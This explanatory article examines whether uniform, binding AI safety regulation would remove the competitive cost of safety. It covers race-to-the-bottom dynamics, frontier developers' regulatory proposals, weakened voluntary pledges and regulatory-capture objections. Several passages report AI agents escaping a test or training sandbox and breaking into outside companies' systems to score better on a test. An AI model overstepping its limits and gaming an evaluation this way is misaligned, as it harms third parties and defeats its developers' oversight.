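# Uniform binding regulation as a way to remove the competitive cost of safety in AI development

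## What the competitive cost of safety is, and what a rule for everyone would change

Uniform binding regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means legal safety requirements that apply to every company in the market and that a government can enforce. One argument for it is that, without it, a company that does more safety work than its rivals may fall behind them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and safety work uses money, time and computing power that could have gone into a faster or better product. Several developers have asked governments for rules that would hold all of them to the same practice.

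The competitive cost of safety is the time, money, computing power or sales that a firm loses to less careful rivals because it invests in safety. This is narrower than the total cost of safety. If a firm and each of its rivals spend $10 million on testing a model, the firm is $10 million poorer but no further behind. Under a common rule, firms still pay for testing, and the most the rule can do is remove the disadvantage of being the only firm that pays.

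### How a careful firm loses ground

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described the sources of this cost in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A careful developer pays for testing, data curation and safety research. It may also lose the advantages of being first, which include the chance to hire scarce researchers, buy scarce hardware and sign up users who later find it a nuisance to switch. It may have to sell a weaker product or decline to build a lucrative one.

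The best-known case of a delayed release is Anthropic's first chatbot, Claude. Anthropic, then a startup of roughly 50 people, finished training the model in the summer of 2022. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei decided to keep testing it internally, partly because he feared that a launch would set off a race to build more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and a rush of investment followed. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In a later podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI because of it. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months.

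Perrigo writes that the loss was likely billions of dollars, but that is a guess, because nobody knows how so small a firm would have fared with an earlier launch. Anthropic bore the commercial loss, while everyone shared the benefit of any extra months before the race, which began anyway when another company launched.

Computing power is easier to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring used about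 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for research or for serving customers.

It is less clear whether OpenAI lost ground by this. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and the two companies might end up on different release schedules. A rival that keeps going may be less careful or better prepared, and outsiders have trouble telling which.

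A firm can also lose sales by turning customers away. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In February 2026, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stripped it of its military contracts after the company refused the department's demands. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that OpenAI secured a contract with the department within hours.

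That second case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss came from a government's decision and, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the designation left the vast majority of Anthropic's customers unaffected. Caution can also attract customers. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the dispute, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". To the extent that this is true, the competitive cost is smaller and the case for a rule to remove it is weaker.

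### From one firm's loss to a race to the bottom

Suppose several firms are building similar systems and each would rather finish first than second. If one firm cuts its testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut their own testing. Once they do, the firms are in roughly the same relative positions as before, but all of them are building riskier systems. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others have done so or may do so.

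Askell and colleagues point out that a firm can act on its expectation that a rival will cut corners, even if it hasn't seen the rival do so.

A firm need not be reckless to cut back on safety testing. Every firm might prefer that all of them test thoroughly rather than that none do, but each might still cut back because its own restraint would not make the others show restraint. Economists call this a collective action problem. Amodei has compared his 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Anthropic later responded to this pressure when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that part of the reasoning was that unilateral commitments made little sense with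 competitors "blazing ahead".

The argument assumes that being first to market is valuable. This isn't always true, because a firm that enters late can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and see what regulators will demand. Askell and colleagues concede this and say they are analysing the more pessimistic scenarios, in which early movers have at least a moderate advantage. The argument also assumes that safety work slows a firm down more than other uses of the same money would. The conflict between safety and competitiveness is milder where safety work makes a product more reliable and so easier to sell.

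Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability law, industry self-regulation and customer pressure together "raise the 'bottom'" by making unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. They did not test this explanation, but the central hope behind a common rule for AI is that it would work the same way, with firms still competing but under a higher minimum standard of safety.

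### Harm to outsiders is a separate problem

Competition is one reason a firm might do too little for safety. Another is that much of the harm from an accident may fall on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. A brake failure endangers the driver, who chose the car and may choose differently next time, but it also endangers pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. Economists call harm to such outsiders a negative externality. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI also harmed outsiders. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes.

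A firm with no rivals would not fall behind by being careful, but it would still have this second reason to underspend on safety, because it would not pay for all the damage it caused. The unpaid share would be larger for very large accidents, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

The two problems call for different levels of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that competition pushes each of two firms to test a new model for two weeks, though each would prefer that both test for two months. The public, which would bear most of the harm from a failure, might want six months. A rule requiring two months would fully solve the firms' problem, because neither would fall behind the other by testing for as long as it prefers, but it would leave most of the public's problem unsolved. So a developer can sincerely want a common rule but want one that is weaker than the public interest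 requires.

A rule can target the competitive cost of safety or the harm to outsiders. A shared testing requirement directly addresses the competitive cost, and it also addresses harm to outsiders if lawmakers set the standard high enough. Liability law starts with the harm, by making firms pay for the damage they cause. Mandatory insurance partly addresses both problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, proposes that developers carry insurance for catastrophic risks, on the grounds that insurers would then require minimum precautions from all of them.

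### What "uniform" and "binding" mean, and what a rule can equalise

A rule is uniform if it applies to every competitor in the market, and binding if the law requires compliance and backs the requirement with penalties or a power to block the activity. A rule can have one property without the other. A pledge that every developer signs is uniform but not binding, since any of them can withdraw, as Anthropic did from its promise to pause. A safety condition in a single government contract binds only the firm that signed it. To give a careful firm some assurance that its rivals bear the same burden, a rule must be both uniform and binding, and somebody must check compliance.

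Firms under a uniform rule may still behave differently, because most proposals set a minimum standard that every covered firm must meet and may exceed. Their costs also differ, since a firm with better testing tools will meet the same standard more cheaply.

What the rule covers also matters, because proposals for AI fall into three kinds that remove different parts of the competitive cost.

Under a **disclosure** rule, a developer must publish information such as its safety policy, test results or accidents. This removes the advantage of keeping quiet about risks, but a firm may still do very little for safety as long as it says so. The rule works only if customers, investors or officials respond to what they read. Askell and colleagues doubted that ordinary buyers could judge the safety of complex AI systems, much as airline passengers cannot judge aviation software.

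**Safeguards and testing.** Here the developer must take precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or monitoring what it does during training. If every developer had to run monitoring like OpenAI's, none could gain by leaving it out. They would still compete on everything the rule did not cover, including how quickly they completed the required tests.

A pace limit restricts how fast firms may advance AI capability, whatever safeguards they have. It might cap the computing power used for a single model or require an interval between model generations. Only this kind of rule acts directly on the reward for speed, which drives the race. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition that urged the US government to back an international framework able to slow development.

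Safeguard rules and pace limits can be hard to tell apart in practice. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing is less about a fixed delay than about developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, Axios reported. On that view, a demanding safeguard rule already limits pace, though the length of the delay varies. But a firm that passes every test quickly may proceed under a safeguard rule, while a true pace limit would still make it wait.

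### Why the comparison is with nuclear power and aviation

The worry that competition reduces safety is older than AI. From the 1980s, a group of researchers studied organizations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures, which they called high-reliability organizations. Their cases were nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres. Boin and van Eeten (2013), in *The Resilient Organization*, list the features these shared, including high technical competence, a clear idea of which events must never happen and a culture of caution at every level. Schulman (2021) adds an external condition: the public's steady dread of such accidents gives the organizations stable financial, political and regulatory support for putting safety first.

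Critics asked how much of the record was due to that shelter. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, objected that in most of the organizations studied, safety was the only goal or the main reason for existing. A carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather and lose little. Most companies exist to sell something, and their managers often say that safety comes first while pressing staff to meet deadlines. AI developers are plainly in the same position as these companies, and no government is likely to excuse them from competing. A common rule is proposed as a substitute for that shelter, since a firm cannot fall behind its rivals by taking precautions that they must all take too. The research on high reliability does not test this proposal, because its classic cases mostly had no rivals.

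Nuclear power and commercial aviation come closer to a test. In both, profit-seeking companies run equipment whose failure can kill many people at once, including people who never bought the product, and a regulator must approve the equipment in advance. Nuclear plants need a licence to be built and run. Before aircraft of a new design may enter service, the design needs a type certificate, which is a regulator's finding that it meets the safety rules.

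The likeness is limited by how well each technology is understood. Schulman notes that high-reliability organizations understand their systems well, from physical principles and long experience, so they can agree on what counts as an error. AI developers have no comparable understanding of theirs. "We grow them, rather than create them directly," Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo about AI systems. Reactors and airliners may therefore be a better guide to how a common rule affects competition than to what a rule for AI should contain.

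Proposals for such a rule commonly raise three worries. The first is regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms shape the rule or its enforcement to suit themselves, perhaps by supporting requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. The second is regulatory lag. AI may change faster than officials can revise their requirements, so that firms pass tests designed for the dangers of earlier models. The third is that the rule may not cover some competitors, such as foreign companies, developers that relocate or models that anyone can download. Competition from them would again put pressure on regulated firms to cut safety.

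## Why AI developers ask for rules that bind their competitors too

AI developers who ask for a common rule argue that safety work is costly, so a rival can gain ground by skipping it, and that promises to do the work weaken as competition gets harder. They say a law that binds every company would prevent rivals from undercutting careful developers, who could then keep doing safety work without losing ground.

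Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill on disclosure by large AI developers, in September 2025. It argued that competition might otherwise push companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs", and that the law would give them "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional" (Anthropic, 2025).

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox. They wanted shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

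### From a licence to a speed limit

AI developers first asked for licences and tests. In May 2023 Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. A month later, OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) included a section on registering and licensing highly capable models. Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever wanted such rules only for the most powerful systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to technology far below that level. In July 2023 Dario Amodei asked senators for a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models.

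In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 he expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take. He feared that an early law would impose pointless requirements and miss the real risks. So Anthropic settled for backing transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that lawmakers would learn from the disclosures what stricter rules should target.

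By June 2026 he thought the evidence existed, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity. He proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

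Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published plans within about five weeks of Amodei's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three. In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. It would start with voluntary reviews of models before release, and these could later become a condition of sale. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States and based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage to make them comply.

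In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic accepted the evaluators unilaterally and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety research "without sacrificing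 commercial advantage".

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a similar argument that month in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that AI-accelerated AI development demands "more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted developers to be required to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent, and governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. The safety requirements would apply only to the handful of well-funded companies at the frontier.

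Anthropic and OpenAI both went further on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve its own successors, to prevent full recursive self-improvement from beginning, and would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He also warned that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The suggested measure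 is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

| Proposal | Main requirement | What it would equalise | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate testimony, May 2023 | Licence for work above a capability threshold | Safeguards | A new US agency |
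| Anthropic, endorsement of SB 53, September 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Disclosure | California, through fines |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Independent tests for four dangers | Safeguards, some disclosure | The US government, with power to block a model |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Reviews before release, voluntary at first | Safeguards, once the reviews become mandatory | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |
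| Altman, mid-2026 | International certification | Safeguards | A US-led forum, through access to models and markets |
| Lehane, September 2026 | Testing, monitoring and incident reports; shared criteria for slowing down | Disclosure and safeguards, possibly pace | Federal government, under a law from Congress |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Embedded evaluators, waiting periods and limits on the rate of progress | All three | Governments, with evaluators checking compliance |
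| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Agreed limits on capability | Pace | Nobody named |

Over three years, developers' requests expanded to cover more of the competitive cost of safety. The most recent ones address the reward for speed directly, but they are also the least developed. Amodei's FAA-style plan from June specifies who could stop a release and on what grounds, while OpenAI's proposed capability limits, which would restrain the race more directly, have no designated enforcer.

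### Whether safety costs ground and rivals skip it

Developers often report a competitive cost but seldom measure it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some training and shifting resources towards safety. Altman said the shift would have a cost but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Neither that remark nor the later phrase "real competitive cost" came with a figure for lost customers or time.

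OpenAI has also argued that safety is good for business. Lehane wrote in September that safety "does not stand in the way of progress" and that widespread adoption of AI requires strong safeguards. Safety can still be a competitive disadvantage in the short term, because a safeguard may delay a model's release even if it helps to sell later models.

Some safety practices cost developers much more than others. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that the bill would formalise practices that it and many others already followed, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches while competing hard. Writing up a safety policy costs these companies little, but it is expensive to stop a large training run or to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a foreign intelligence service. The argument for a common rule is strongest for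 expensive measures like these.

Some rivals do skip steps, at least for a time. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, according to *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. Anybody could see that Meta had no framework, but it is much harder for outsiders to see how thoroughly a company tests its models or how closely it watches its own AI agents, which is where skipping steps would save the most. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

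### What happened to the voluntary promises

The best evidence that promises weaken under competition comes from the companies' own safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready.

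Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, dropped the pause. Williams and Freund compared the old and new texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They found that Anthropic had also withdrawn its unilateral commitment to meet RAND Security Level 4 in the future, which would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers. That commitment became only a recommendation for the whole industry, as did the promise to argue in detail, once AI could automate much of AI research, that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular public reports on the overall risk from its models. It also added a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

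The reason, according to the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Semafor reported that a board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

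This fits the developers' argument closely, but some details weaken it as evidence. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of pressure. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund explain that a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second version widened the exception to cover cases where any rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

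Competition was only part of the reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very costly measures or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the highest level of security was not yet possible. A law binding every developer would not have solved either problem, because companies would still have a reason to deny crossing a legal threshold and would still be unable to provide that level of security.

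An appendix to the July version sets out what Anthropic promises when its rivals' conduct is known:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it can.
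- If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" sets a very high bar, roughly a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. The list also doesn't commit Anthropic to delay if a reckless rival is about to finish a model as powerful as Anthropic's. In that case Anthropic has no clear lead and lacks evidence that all its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, but it has not committed to doing so in the situation where a race to the bottom would occur.

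A binding rule could help close that gap. If a regulator required strong safety arguments from every frontier developer and checked them, Anthropic would have the evidence that its second promise depends on. In its policy, Anthropic describes government or other third-party oversight of all relevant developers as probably the best way to implement the industry recommendations.

Other leading developers also have safety policies that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework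 had a looser condition in its February 2025 version. The company wrote that some measures would do little for society unless all the relevant developers took them, and that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Both texts predate the incidents of 2026, and the companies revise these documents often. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's framework requires it to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and he did not make this conditional on what rivals do. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and security, quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same.

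These clauses show what companies reserve the right to do, which is weaker evidence than a company actually cutting its safeguards because a rival had. The events of 2026 partly point the other way, since OpenAI paused some of its work with no law requiring it and Anthropic delayed its next training run. The argument has to be that companies cannot keep up such restraint for long, or on the scale that safety may require. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both believe no single company could slow development without regulatory input. Landymore (2026) was less sympathetic, mocking Altman in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* for worrying about a pace that he is in a better position than almost anyone to change.

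### The race to the top

Amodei has long made a second argument, which is in some tension with the first. He thinks a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competition pushes other developers towards better safety practices. His November essay gives hiring as an example. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and other developers can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

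If this is right, a careful company makes up some of the competitive cost of safety by attracting staff as well as customers. If a practice is popular enough with both, those gains might outweigh the cost, and companies would adopt it without a law. Amodei does not go that far. He calls the race to the bottom "very real" and the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it. His evidence on hiring is his own recollection, and he does not report how many candidates said what or which companies changed as a result.

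Safety frameworks offer a better test of the race-to-the-top theory. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that followed. The frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is a success for the theory, and it suggests that voluntary practice can provide a basis for regulation. But the process was slow, with Meta taking 17 months to follow, and *Don't rely on a race to the top* concludes that such competition needs a legal minimum alongside it. Williams and Freund also worried that companies which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's would treat version 3.0 of that policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

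The two arguments are easier to reconcile if they apply to different practices. Publishing a framework is cheap and visible, so it can win a company credit with recruits. Pausing a model or defending it against a foreign state costs far more, and recruits and customers can't easily see the benefit. In 2026 Anthropic kept and extended its public reporting but withdrew its promises to pause and to maintain security that could withstand a state. It still promises to copy a single competitor's better safeguard, but only where the cost is similar or lower. On this reading, developers need a binding rule mainly for the expensive measures.

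Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works best when the careful company is in the lead, because others then have more reason to copy it, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company that follows this strategy therefore adds to the pressure it wants a law to relieve.

### Which rules would stop a rival from undercutting

The last step of the argument is that law stops developers from undercutting each other on safety. How far it does so depends on the rule, and some of the developers' proposals would still allow much of this undercutting.

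Anthropic praised SB 53 for levelling the field, but the law puts competitors on equal terms only in what they must disclose. A company must publish a framework and can be fined for breaking its own commitments, but it has wide freedom in choosing them. Since Anthropic and its main competitors already published such frameworks, the law's chief effect on them is to stop them from quietly abandoning the practice later, which is a useful protection against promises weakening.

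OpenAI's *Frontier safety blueprint* (June 2026) goes further. It proposes to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, and make it the main federal institution for frontier safety. Evaluation before release would be mandatory, but the evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. If CAISI had too few testers to meet its deadlines, a rival might release its model without the results while a careful developer waited for them.

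Hassabis's plan would have a similar weakness while the reviews stayed voluntary. Amodei's June proposal comes closest to the fourth step as the developers state it, because a company that failed the tests could not sell its model. But the government could act only on the four named dangers, and a company that passed quickly could still pull ahead. Amodei turned to speed limits three months later, which suggests that he no longer thought testing finished models was enough.

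### When developers lobbied the other way

The same companies have opposed or tried to limit binding rules, sometimes while asking for others. The first major case was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first opposed it and later offered hedged support, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added "we are not certain of this". Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic later criticised its prescriptive technical mandates, which is consistent with Amodei's explanation that the risks were then too unclear for detailed rules. The bill would have bound Anthropic's large competitors too, but that was not enough to win the company's firm support.

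OpenAI's position has changed more. In January 2025 it published an economic blueprint that, in the view of the advocacy group ARI, rejected the need for government oversight, which the company had stressed two years earlier. ARI's *Star-Spangled AI* attributes the shift to the change of power in Washington. That spring OpenAI told the White House that people's freedom to use AI needed protection from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* urged California to avoid requirements that duplicated or conflicted with federal and allied ones.

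By September 2026 Lehane was listing SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI had supported, and he endorsed four more California bills. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company originally opposed SB 53 and later pushed to toughen it. Euronews reported the change under the headline *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to reconsider some bills. That is plausible, given what its agents had done in July, but a company that expects regulation anyway also has good reason to help write it. Critics go further and suspect regulatory capture.

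The sharpest conflict is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Lehane describes OpenAI's approach as "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching safety laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. Meanwhile, Brockman helps fund a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that is trying to preempt state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. His donations are not OpenAI's policy, but he is its president, and two months later he co-signed its call for limits on superintelligence.

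Federal preemption of state AI laws can be consistent with the case for a uniform rule. A single strong federal law would bind every American developer equally and spare them from complying with many different state laws. But if the federal law is weak, preemption holds everyone to the same low standard and stops states from raising it. A developer worried about careless rivals would want federal law to set a minimum standard and let states exceed it.

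Critics attacked Anthropic over leaked draft text for a federal AI law, and Amodei replied in a long post on X in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei conceded that the preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill. He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation, and said it would support the five elements of his November essay, with federal law serving mainly as a minimum standard.

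## The objection that such rules protect the largest firms

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has called Dario Amodei's plan for regulating AI obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that it would produce rules that large firms can afford to follow but start-ups cannot. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI leaders beg*, he wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

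A uniform rule burdens small firms more than large ones if its costs are fixed, meaning that they do not grow with a firm's sales. Suppose that the tests, audits and paperwork under a new rule cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, so the same cost would be 0.03% of its revenue.

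Sacks added that big labs can absorb the cost especially well when they sell a single family of models, and that the approach fails for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If each model needs a $500,000 assessment, a lab with three models pays $1.5 million, while a much smaller firm that adapts 40 models for its clients pays $20 million. He has also warned that developers would have to wait for approval from a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Delay can hurt a start-up more than a large lab, which can sell its older models in the meantime.

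Not every safety requirement works like this. The cost of monitoring like OpenAI's grows with the activity monitored, so a small developer would pay little. Amodei's November plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. That would probably be the biggest setback for the developers whose newest models are best at AI research. Sacks's argument is strongest against audits, legal work and specialist staff, which a firm needs in similar amounts whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

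Defenders of open models, whose weights anyone can download, also object that such rules could drive those models out. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complex compliance programme. Without open models, he argued, businesses would have little choice but to rent access to a model from a company such as Anthropic. He compared this to makers of brand-name drugs designing the approval process for generic ones. Open developers would also struggle to recover the cost of compliance, because other firms can run their models without paying them.

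But open models carry their own risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that users can download and customise until few guardrails remain. Amodei says he wants rules that address these risks while leaving room for open models. However, a rule that makes developers control how people use a model after release would be far harder to meet for a developer of open models than for one that keeps its weights private.

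Some critics object mainly to who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). People who want regulation can share this worry. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

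### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

The classic source for this suspicion is economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer control of entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

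Stigler's example closest to a safety rule is the limits on truck size and weight, which every American state had by the early 1930s. The limits had a sensible public purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, but railroads were losing freight to trucks and wanted tight limits. Stigler compared 48 states and found that the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks could not easily take, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The limits reflected both the condition of the roads and the interests of competitors, so regulation can have a real public purpose and still be subject to capture.

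Stigler's theory doesn't predict that the largest firms always win, though, because he thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article and gives the article's most famous line as the main example.

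Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a firm can profit at its competitors' expense without cutting prices. They modelled a dominant firm competing with many small ones. If something raises the small firms' cost of producing each extra unit, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if, at its original level of output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. For example, if a new standard lets it charge $3 more per unit and adds $1 to its average cost, it earns $2 more on every unit, even if no rival closes. The gain is smaller when customers buy much less as the price rises.

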